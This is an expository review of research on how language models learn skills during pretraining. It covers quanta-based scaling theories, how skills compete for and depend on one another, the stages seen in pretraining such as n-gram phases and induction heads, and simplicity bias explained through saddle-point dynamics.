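If the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law, the sizes of the groups should too. Michaud and colleagues found that the average loss of the Pythia models fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest model, which broke the trend. Under the hypothesis, this implies that frequencies fall with rank at an exponent of −1.083. At that rate, a model that had learned a million quanta would still lack the relevant one for about 30 percent of its predictions.

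The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with very different ones. A range from −1.04 to −1.44 allows *α* to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the value for language and the value in the toy problem. When they tried the method on the toy problem, where they knew the slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The method also treats every token as monogenic, although most tokens in the earlier analysis seemed not to be.

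### Evidence from scaling laws

According to the derivation, if the scaling exponent for parameters is *α*, the exponent for data should be *α*/(*α* + 1). DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 put the parameter exponent at about 0.34, which implies 0.25 for data. Its published data exponent was fairly close, at 0.28, but a later analysis of the same results, cited in *Physics of Skill Learning*, gave 0.37, which is much further off. Michaud and colleagues also looked at exponents from many other studies, compiled by the researcher Pablo Villalobos, and judged them too messy to show whether the relation holds. The loss in Pythia's training runs fell more slowly than the formula predicts, with an exponent between 0.037 and 0.06 instead of 0.077, while the loss in the toy problem fell faster than predicted.

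In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared formulas for the loss. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with repeated passes over datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens. A shortage of data raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones. The standard formula implies that the increase is the same for every model, because it has separate terms for parameters and data.

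Under the quanta hypothesis, extra data does little for a small model because the model runs out of room for quanta before it runs out of examples. Xu and colleagues based a formula on this idea but made the limit gradual instead of abrupt. It fit the data better than the Chinchilla formula, a stricter quanta formula and an earlier formula for repeated data, and the ranking held on another team's results. The fit supports the idea that parameters and data jointly limit what a model learns, but it is weak evidence for quanta themselves, because total loss can't be used to tell whether a model learned in discrete units.

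### Usefulness and difficulty

According to the hypothesis, models learn the most useful quanta first. The usefulness of a quantum is the amount by which it lowers the average loss, which is its frequency multiplied by the loss it saves each time:

$$\text{usefulness}_k = p_k\,(b_k - a_k)$$

In the derivation, ordering quanta by usefulness is the same as ordering them by frequency only because every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on each token it helps with. Suppose one quantum helps with one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on it by 0.1, while another helps with one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on it by 3. The rarer one lowers the average loss by 0.0003 and the common one by 0.0001, so the rarer one should be learned first. Michaud and colleagues checked some other assumptions about these reductions, including one in which rarer tokens start with a higher loss, and still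 got power laws or something close to them. The scaling law can therefore hold when the reductions are unequal, but frequency alone may no longer determine the learning order.

Some skills are also harder to learn than others. The toy problem concealed this because every subtask had the same form. Minniti and colleagues revised the theory to include difficulty. They start from the same observation, that only examples which need a quantum contribute to learning it. If *s* is the average progress that the gradients of those examples make toward the quantum and *η* is the learning rate, the model's progress per step is about *η·p·s*. If it has a distance *d* to cover, the learning time is

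$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\, p_q\, s_q} \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

*κ* is called the conditional complexity because it depends on what the model has already learned. For instance, a network may learn to compute the eighth power of a number much more easily once it can square numbers. Under the revised rule, a skill that is ten times rarer than another but twenty times easier should be learned first.

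To test this, Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the answer to one, the parent, is an ingredient in the answer to the other, the child. When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents' answers. The researchers varied only how often each kind of question came up, so this is good evidence that frequency can change the learning order, at least in small networks. Frequency could also have been less important in the earlier experiments than it seemed, because none of their tasks was a prerequisite for another.

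Minniti and colleagues also trained a small language model to write numerals such as 346 in English words, then recovered candidate quanta from its checkpoints. The candidates that formed later tended to be less frequent and to involve more parts of the network. This agrees with the revised rule, although the number of parts is only a rough proxy for difficulty. The researchers have not yet tested the theory on ordinary text.

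The original theory treats quanta as independent, so learning one has no effect on how soon a model learns another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. Liu and colleagues, who tested nine language models on 91 tasks, also object that the theory leaves how skills relate to one another largely unexplored.

### Forecasting when a capability will arrive

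Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast future capabilities if they could estimate how often each one would help predict the training text. The theory would also explain how suddenly a capability arrives. Performance on a task should jump if the quanta it needs are close together in the learning order, and rise gradually if they are far apart.

This kind of forecast requires comparison with a skill whose emergence time is known. Suppose a model takes 10 billion tokens to learn a skill that helps with one token in 10,000, and we want to predict when it will learn an equally difficult skill that helps with one token in a million.

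| How learning time depends on frequency | Forecast for the rarer skill |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/*p*, as in the theory | 1 trillion tokens |
| Proportional to *p* to the power −0.81, as in the toy problem | about 420 billion tokens |
| At most doubled by rarity, as in the simulation with signs only | 20 billion tokens |

In all three cases the rarer skill is learned second, but the earliest and latest forecasts differ by a factor of 50. If the skills also differed in difficulty, the range would be wider and the order could reverse.

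The frequency itself is also hard to estimate. The relevant frequency is how often a skill lowers the loss, which can differ a great deal from how often its subject comes up. Addition helps a model continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", but it also helps with the last line of an invoice, where no plus sign appears. The frequency of facts is easier to estimate because researchers can search the data for documents that state them. A forecaster needs a list of the other quanta before training starts, but Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find them only after training, and that the results often don't correspond to skills that people would recognize.

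For one mechanism, researchers have found a formula that works in advance, and frequency isn't in it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They varied the batch size *B*, the number of passages per training step, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens per passage. The number of training tokens at which the heads began to form was close to

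$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. For Pythia, which used batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, or roughly step 390 of 143,000.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, because repetition makes an induction head useful. With more repetition, the heads developed faster once they had started to form. The heads also started forming somewhat earlier, but this shift was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.64, *p*-value 0.12). The experiment had so few conditions that it could have missed a moderate effect. When only 30 percent of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed within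 the billion tokens of training.

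## How learning one skill can speed up or delay another

A model's skills share the same weights, so a training step that improves one skill can also improve or worsen another. The original quanta hypothesis treats skills as independent, with each skill's frequency determining when the model learns it. Several other theories describe how skills interact, and their predictions differ most when a common skill depends on a rare one.

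### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

One meaning of "prerequisite" is a skill that another task logically requires. For example, nobody can reliably work out the tens digit of a sum without knowing whether the ones digits produce a carry. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) draws such requirements as a graph, with an arrow between two steps wherever one needs the other's output.

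"Prerequisite" can also mean a skill that people learn earlier, as children learn to add the ones column before the tens. *CurLL* (2025) built a prerequisite graph from the stages of child development and used a language model to judge which skills build on which. Some of the model's judgments were wrong. For example, it made a later-stage English skill a prerequisite for an earlier-stage science skill.

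Finally, a skill can be called a prerequisite if training on it measurably helps a model learn another skill. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, trained a model to give single digits of three-digit sums. The model reached the same loss on the ones digit in 32 percent fewer steps when half of its problems asked for the tens digit instead. The ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digit, and schools teach it first, so the tens digit is a prerequisite only in this measured sense. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) similarly reports that models failed to learn any of the lower digits when researchers replaced the thousands digits in sums with random digits.

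Even less closely related training can help. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model that trained on formal derivations before ordinary text pulled ahead of a model without that preparation within its first billion tokens of text, and finished with a perplexity about 1 percent lower. From here on, "prerequisite" means something that measurably improves later learning when it is learned first.

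### How a common skill delays a rare one

Learning one skill can also delay another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parity tasks. The network's performance on the rarer task began to improve quickly only once it had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

The Geometry model is a simplified picture of training meant to explain how learning one skill affects another. Each skill is a direction in the space of all the weights, and the skill's level is the distance the weights have moved along it. In the basic version, the directions are at right angles, so movement along one doesn't change the level of another skill, and any interference must come from the optimizer.

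Suppose the common skill contributes 0.009 to the gradient for some weight and the rare skill contributes −0.001. Plain gradient descent moves the weight in proportion to the sum, 0.008, so the rare skill makes the step slightly smaller. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the sum takes the same step it would take without the rare skill. Once the common skill is nearly learned, its contribution might shrink to 0.0005. The sum then becomes negative, and the step helps the rare skill. Adam's behavior is between that of plain gradient descent and the sign-only optimizer.

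The Resource model drops the geometry and keeps only this competition. Let *u*ᵢ be the part of skill *i* that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls to 0, and let *p*ᵢ be the skill's frequency. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

Each skill's share of the network's progress is proportional to *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, the strength of that skill's gradient. *N*₀ represents wasted progress. In simulations, *N*₀ grew with noisier gradients, smaller batches and higher learning rates.

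If a model is learning two skills and no training is wasted, the fractions learned of each skill always add up to the time elapsed, where one unit is the time a single skill would take by itself. If the skills make up 90 and 10 percent of the data, the common one is 95 percent learned after 1.23 units, when the rare one is only 28 percent learned. The rare one reaches 95 percent after 1.95 units.

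| Frequencies | Common skill 95% learned | Rare skill 95% learned | Rare skill, with *N*₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.23 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.98 | 1.95 | 4.95 |

Without waste, the rare skill's learning time hardly depends on its frequency. Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill would take 9 times as long as the common skill in the second row and 99 times as long in the third. Even a little waste restores much of that dependence, because it adds a delay proportional to 1/*p*. At a frequency of 0.1 percent, the same *N*₀ would increase the rare skill's learning time to about 32 units. The Domino effect should therefore be strongest among fairly common skills and weaken for very rare ones.

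The Domino model, with its strictly sequential learning, is the extreme case, with no waste and huge gaps between frequencies. Each skill takes the same time *t*₀, so after *S* steps the network has learned *S/t*₀ skills. If frequencies fall with rank as in the quanta hypothesis, the excess loss after *n* skills is proportional to *n* to the power −*α*, so

$$L - a \;\propto\; \left(\frac{S}{t_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

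The exponent for training steps is then *α*, the same as for parameters, whereas the quanta model predicts the smaller value *α*/(*α* + 1).

| Case | Exponent for parameters | Quanta prediction for data or steps | Domino prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem with 500 subtasks | 0.40 (in theory) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28, or 0.37 in a later analysis |
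| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

The Domino model does better on the toy problem and on the later analysis of Chinchilla, but neither model fits Pythia. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the Domino model fully describes how loss scales.

The advantage of sign-based optimizers also depends on how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank. With such data, a vocabulary 100 times larger requires almost 100 times as many steps of plain gradient descent to reach a small error, but only about 10 times as many steps of sign descent. When frequencies fall more steeply, sign descent scales worse than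 plain gradient descent.

### Competition in larger networks

If sharing weights causes the delay, separating the weights should remove it. Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99 percent of the time. In nearly all of 100 runs, an ordinary network took at least twice as long to learn to square that number as the other. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, it learned both squares at about the same time in most runs.

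Language models probably have more skills than independent directions to represent them, so the directions for different skills must overlap. Progress on one skill then directly helps or harms others. In simulations with more skills than directions, some skills never improved, and some ended up worse than random guessing.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found competition of this kind in language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They measured how much the changes in loss on individual tokens, Δℓᵢ, cancel out:

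$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

Early in training, when the loss starts to fall more slowly, *D*, the fraction of the total change in token losses that cancels out, rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, every 52.5 units of improvement on some tokens come with 47.5 units of deterioration on others. This increase in cancellation slowed overall improvement by a factor of about ten, while smaller changes on individual tokens slowed it by a further factor of only 1.5. The measurements track tokens rather than skills, so they are evidence of competition but don't identify which skills are held back.

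### How components help

Liu and colleagues also trained a network on three equally common tasks. In two of them, it had to compute the parity of a pair of bits, and in the third, the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had mastered both pairs. Learning the pairs must have helped, because the network learned the third task much later when the researchers changed it to use four unrelated bits. The greater difficulty of four-bit parity therefore can't be the only reason for the timing.

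Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a stronger effect with a 16-bit parity task built from four 4-bit ones. When trained on equal amounts of data for the composite task and each of its four components, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it, although they saw five times as many composite examples. A likely reason is that a network that can already solve the four components only needs to combine their answers, while finding all 16 bits at once is exponentially harder. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks have effects this strong.

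### Skill-It and skill graphs

In 2023, Chen, Roberts and colleagues tried to use such effects to choose training data, with a method called Skill-It. It starts from a graph of skills, in which an edge runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of data for A and B learns B with no more total data than a model trained only on data for B. Data for A can then replace at least half of the data for B.

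To find the graph's edges by brute force, researchers train a model on each skill alone and on every pair, for the same number of steps. They draw an edge from A to B if the loss on B is lower after training on the pair than after training on B alone. With 23 skills, this takes 276 training runs. Researchers can approximate the graph with 23 short runs, one per skill, by measuring how much each run lowers the loss on all the other skills. They can also estimate the graph on a small model and use that graph to train a larger one.

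Useful graphs have a moderate share of the possible edges. When the researchers divided the Alpaca instruction dataset by instruction type, the graph had 97.4 percent of the possible edges, so each type helped with almost all the others. The graph for legal texts divided by source had only 3.9 percent. The graph for Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, had 42.7 percent when the tasks were divided by category.

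During training, Skill-It repeatedly resets the share of data for each skill *i*:

$$p_i \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} L_j\Big)$$

*L*ⱼ is the current loss on skill *j*, summed in practice over the last few rounds, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge from *i* to *j*. A skill gets more data if the model is still bad at that skill or at another skill it helps with. Suppose A helps B with strength 0.5, each skill helps itself with strength 1, and *η* is 1. If the losses are 1 on A and 2 on B, each skill gets half of the data. Without the edge from A to B, A would get 27 percent. When the losses have fallen to 0.1 on A and 1.5 on B, A's share with the edge drops to 34 percent.

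Skill-It raised accuracy about 36 percentage points above random sampling on puzzles that require following a chain of up to five statements. A model learned to add ones digits in 59 percent fewer steps than when it trained on ones digits alone. On Natural Instructions, the loss was 5.3 percent lower for writing questions in Spanish and 13.6 percent lower for judging a text's stance than with training on the target skill alone. In the largest test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher after 1 billion extra tokens, in a fixed mixture set using the graph, than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from every source. Because the mixture was fixed, this result doesn't support changing it over time.

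Later results were more modest. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared Skill-It and other methods with equal sampling, which takes the same amount of text from every source. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources. Skill-It beat equal sampling on five, but lowered perplexity by only about 0.5 to 2 percent, and it did worse on a mix of code and web pages. When the extra training for estimating the graph was limited to half of a full run, Skill-It beat equal sampling on only three of the six. No existing method beat equal sampling on all six.

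The team, whose first author was also the first author of Skill-It, traced the failures to inaccurate estimates of how training on one source affects the loss on another. Skill-It measures these effects once, before the main run. A new method that measured them throughout training beat equal sampling on all six combinations, though by only 0.27 perplexity points on average.

A more basic limitation is that the graph does not show when a model learns each skill. An edge from A to B means that data for A help the model learn B, but the model could still learn B first.

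### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that learning to combine skills, rather than use each one separately, takes much less extra training than the number of possible combinations suggests. Ten thousand skills form about 50 million pairs and more than 10²⁷ sets of eight.

The theory treats text as short pieces that each require a random set of *k* skills to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a piece, and the theory assumes that errors on them closely track the model's excess loss. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on pieces that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on pieces that need both.

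Using the mathematics of random graphs, Arora and Goyal prove that if a model makes mistakes on a fraction *θ* of the pieces, it must have at least a certain competence on most skills. If the pieces are joined in twos, at most a fraction 2*θ* of the joined pieces contain a mistake, and each one uses 2*k* random skills, which can be regarded as *k* random pairs. Once the model improves enough to halve its mistakes, at most a fraction *θ* of the joined pieces contain a mistake, so the guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs.

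Under the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times as many parameters and tokens roughly halve the excess loss, which should double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. If a model reaches that level on single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, larger models should reach it on pairs by 100 billion, sets of four by 1 trillion and sets of eight by 10 trillion. Most of those sets of eight would never have occurred in the training text. These token counts are upper limits, so models could learn the combinations sooner.

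Part of this closeness comes from the definition of competence. If a piece needs five skills and the model fails because it lacks one, the failure counts against all five. This lowers the scores for single skills, bringing them closer to the scores for combinations. A model might succeed much earlier on a test that isolates one skill. The theory also compares models of different sizes, so applying it to checkpoints from one training run is an extrapolation.

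One theory has no prerequisites among skills, because it treats a combination of skills as a piece of text that needs several skills at once. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead arranges skills in levels and assumes that a model acquires a higher skill only after learning all the lower ones that skill requires.

### Rare components and common composites

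The accounts make these predictions when a component and the composite task it serves differ in frequency:

| Account | Rare component, common composite | Common component, rare composite |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta hypothesis | Composite first, and much earlier | Component first, and much earlier |
| Domino model | Composite first, component soon after | Component first, composite soon after |
| Resource model with required components | Component first, despite its rarity | Component first |
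| Skill-It | No order, but extra data for the component speeds up the composite if there is an edge | No order, but the composite needs less data of its own if there is an edge |
| Arora and Goyal | Cannot occur, because every text that needs the combination also needs the component | Component first, with a longer wait for rarer combinations |

The theories can be clearly told apart only when a component is rare. To represent required components, Liu and colleagues multiplied a skill's learning rate by a factor that stays small until the skill's components are learned. They then simulated a chain of three skills in which the first was the rarest and the last the most common, and the network still learned them in the order of the chain. But their formula assumes that a composite skill can't be learned any other way. The networks that Minniti and colleagues trained apparently found another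 way when composite tasks were much more common than their components. Language models, too, sometimes pass a test of a composite task before a test of one of its components. The order seems to depend on whether the model can find a way to learn the composite directly, which the networks trained only on 16-bit parity failed to do.

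## Stages that language models pass through in pretraining

Researchers mostly tested the theories of frequency and prerequisites on artificial tasks. In ordinary pretraining, the order of learning is easiest to see in the text a model writes at successive checkpoints. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124-million-parameter model five times with different seeds and had the checkpoints continue short passages.

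| Step | Training tokens | What the models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Random tokens, such as "gush", "liqueur" and "Jakarta" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | Almost nothing but "the", commas and periods (99.8% of tokens) |
| 1,000 | 33 million | Common phrases over and over; 86.5% of continuations contained "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | Mostly coherent sentences, with a three-word phrase repeated at least three times in 10.8% of continuations |
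| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | Sentences that fit the passage better, with 6.0% repetitive |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | Several coherent sentences in a row, with 4.7% repetitive |

Olmo 3 trains on 33 billion tokens in the first 1 percent of its pretraining, so evenly spaced checkpoints from a modern run can miss most of this sequence.

### Word frequencies and short word sequences

The early outputs resemble those of an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the *n* − 1 words before it by counting. A unigram model ignores context and gives each word its overall frequency. A 5-gram model looks at the last four words and checks what followed them in the training text:

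$$p_5(w) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{last four words, then } w)}{\text{count}(\text{last four words})}$$

Chang and colleagues found that their models' predictions came closest to those of a unigram model at about step 1,000, and then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

Word frequencies are the easiest thing to learn because they don't depend on context. The same few weight changes make "the" more likely everywhere, and every batch pushes those weights in the same direction. To learn word pairs, the model must link the current token to the next one. Longer sequences also require attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions. Each longer sequence is also rarer than the shorter ones inside it, so frequency and simplicity would produce the same learning order, and these results can't separate their effects.

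The pattern holds well beyond one design. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analyzed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard architecture, including Pythia and its extra seeds. The researchers also trained small models of two other kinds, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back with attention. They measured the probability that each checkpoint gave to words in over 110,000 sentences absent from the training data, and tried to reproduce those probabilities from three simple heuristics:

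$$\ln p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p_1(w) + \beta_5 \ln p_5(w) + \beta_s\,\text{sim}(w, \text{context})$$

Here *p*₁ is the word's frequency and *p*₅ is its 5-gram probability. The last term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it, as "pilot" is to "airplane".

The coefficients changed in the same way in every model. At first the weight on frequency rose sharply and the weight on similarity rose with it, while the weight on 5-grams dipped slightly below zero. Then the weight on frequency fell as the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally all the coefficients settled. Larger models moved further from plain frequency than smaller ones, but even late in training, models of every size gave common words too much probability.

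At their peak, the three heuristics explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's word probabilities, depending on the model. The peak came early, when the models were mostly reproducing word frequencies. The fit then fell sharply, especially for the largest Pythia models, but stayed above 50 percent. The unexplained part may include sequences longer than five words and relations of meaning too fine for the similarity score to capture. It probably also includes much of what users value in a language model, because Michaelov and colleagues found that the largest models were pulling ahead on standard benchmarks while the heuristics' fit to them was dropping most.

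The researchers suggest that the task of predicting text may itself force models through these phases. The agreement across architectures supports this, but the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so they provide little evidence about later learning. Some agreement is also unavoidable, because English text has these regularities and any model that predicts English well will correlate with them. The timing varied more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of two sizes of GPT-2.

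### How single tokens are learned and forgotten

Chang and colleagues also followed a million individual tokens through training. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its loss had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value it reached. With a vocabulary of 50,000, chance-level loss is 15.6 bits, so a token whose lowest loss is 3.6 bits counts as acquired when its loss falls to 9.6 bits. To measure forgetting, they added up all the later rises in the smoothed loss curve.

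Models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. A token's 5-gram probability mattered more for forgetting than its frequency, perhaps because changes in how a model generalizes mostly affect unlikely continuations. Much forgetting was temporary. Of 269 tokens that were among the most forgotten but ended with very low loss, 92 percent had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that the model later reversed.

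Because the halfway mark is a relative threshold, a token can reach it early even if the models hardly learn it at all. Among the tokens with the lowest 5-gram probabilities, 122 were also among the earliest acquired. For 96 percent of those, the loss never got more than 5 percent better than chance.

Even the unusual peaks and dips in a token's learning curve recurred from run to run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves were. Each run used a different text order, so a sudden change can't be due to what the model read at that step. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning can happen only once the model reaches a particular state, possibly because it builds on earlier learning.

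### Copying with induction heads

The best understood case of such waiting is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers at Anthropic and illustrated the mechanism with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" keeps returning. The model reads the name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". Two attention heads in different layers work together to complete it:

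1. When the name first occurs, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "leys" now carries a record that "urs" came just before.
2. When "urs" comes up again, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for earlier positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

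Given a sequence A B … A, the pair of attention heads predicts B, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by testing models on repeated strings of random tokens, where memorized phrases could not help.

To see how much models gained from context, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was also the only stretch of training where the overall loss curve visibly steepened instead of continuing to flatten. The window's position depends on the setup. For Pythia, Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts its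 start at about 0.8 billion tokens.

The new mechanism made some predictions worse. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the transition, the models predicted "Dursley" again and gave "Potter" a lower probability than before. On a loss curve for that token alone, this would look like forgetting, although the models had improved overall.

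To test whether induction heads cause the gain from context or merely form at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models made the transition, which they normally never do, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and it comes from as few as 15 checkpoints per run. Those models may learn some more general way of passing information between layers during the transition, and induction heads may be just one result of it.

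### Grammar, facts and reasoning

The most detailed evidence on grammar comes from BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". The researchers measured how often the heads' attention picked out a word's correct grammatical partner. They tested grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable.

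The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. Attention to grammatical partners rose sharply at the start of the drop and then leveled off. Only after that did accuracy on the sentence pairs begin to rise sharply. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the structure didn't form and grammatical ability never jumped. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the structure is a prerequisite for the ability, although the penalty doesn't affect only grammar, since a word's grammatical partners also help predict it in other ways.

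Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier drop at around step 6,000, which suggests that the grammatical structure normally crowds out some other useful way of predicting words. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps made the model better at step 100,000 than a normally trained one, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. Keeping the penalty past this earlier drop did lasting damage to the model.

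Models that predict the next word may not have as sharp a grammar stage. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models improved on most grammatical tests in parallel from the start of training. They also cite studies in which models like BERT learned rules of syntax early, and world knowledge and reasoning later and less stably.

Models probably learn facts late because each one is rare. Reasoning has the added difficulty of combining things the model must already represent. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, cites several studies in which models could combine concepts systematically only if those concepts had appeared in varied contexts. Facts and reasoning have no single window comparable to the one in which induction heads form. The evidence on copying and grammar comes from different kinds of model, so it doesn't show which of the two a given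 model learns first.

### Why gradient descent learns simple things first

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. One of several explanations, described in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), is that the bias comes from the architecture, because among random weight settings that fit the training data, those that compute simple functions are the most common.

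*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a good rule minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to state and 1 bit per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits to state and half a bit per example to correct. The crude rule needs fewer total bits below 1,800 examples, and the better rule needs fewer above that. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark switched between rules in the same sequence as an ideal compressor. But their theory concerns how much data a learner has, and it doesn't explain why the loss in a single run goes flat and then drops.

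Saddle points can explain why the loss plateaus and then drops. At a saddle point the gradient is zero but the loss isn't at a minimum, much as a mountain pass is level but has lower ground on two sides. The weights barely move near such a point, so the loss stays nearly constant. Once they drift far enough down one side, the gradient grows and the loss drops, often toward another saddle point.

Consider a network with two layers that has to learn two unrelated patterns, where the strength *s* of a pattern is the correlation between its input and output in the data. Let *a* be how much of the pattern the network has learned, from near 0 up to *s*. If both layers start with equal, tiny weights and training takes very small steps, then

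$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

The factor *a* appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight. When both weights are close to zero, neither gets much of a push. Learning therefore starts extremely slowly, speeds up exponentially and stops when *a* reaches *s*. With strengths of 2 and 1, a starting value of one millionth for both, and a loss equal to half the sum of the squared gaps (*s* − *a*)², training goes like this:

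| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.49 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.3% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 9 | 100% | 98% | 0.00 |

There is a plateau near 2.5 and another just below 0.5. A pattern is half learned at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/a_0 - 1)}{2s}$$

where *a*₀ is the starting value. That gives 3.6 for the strong pattern and 6.9 for the weak one. Raising the starting value to 0.1 moves the times to 0.7 and 1.1, and the two drops merge. If the patterns were equally strong, the network would learn them together, with no plateau in between.

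The two patterns in this example have no effect on each other. Yet in every run that starts from similarly small weights, the model makes little progress on the weak pattern for a long time and then learns it quickly. Sudden, repeatable learning is therefore weaker evidence that a skill has prerequisites. Slow growth from a small start could explain some of the sudden changes that Chang and colleagues observed, which would still fit their broader claim that the model must first reach a certain state.

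In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend this picture to several kinds of network. They call a solution simple if it needs few units, which may be neurons, image filters or attention heads. They prove that any point where a small network's gradient is zero also exists in a larger network of the same design, usually as a saddle. Training can then move from one saddle to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time.

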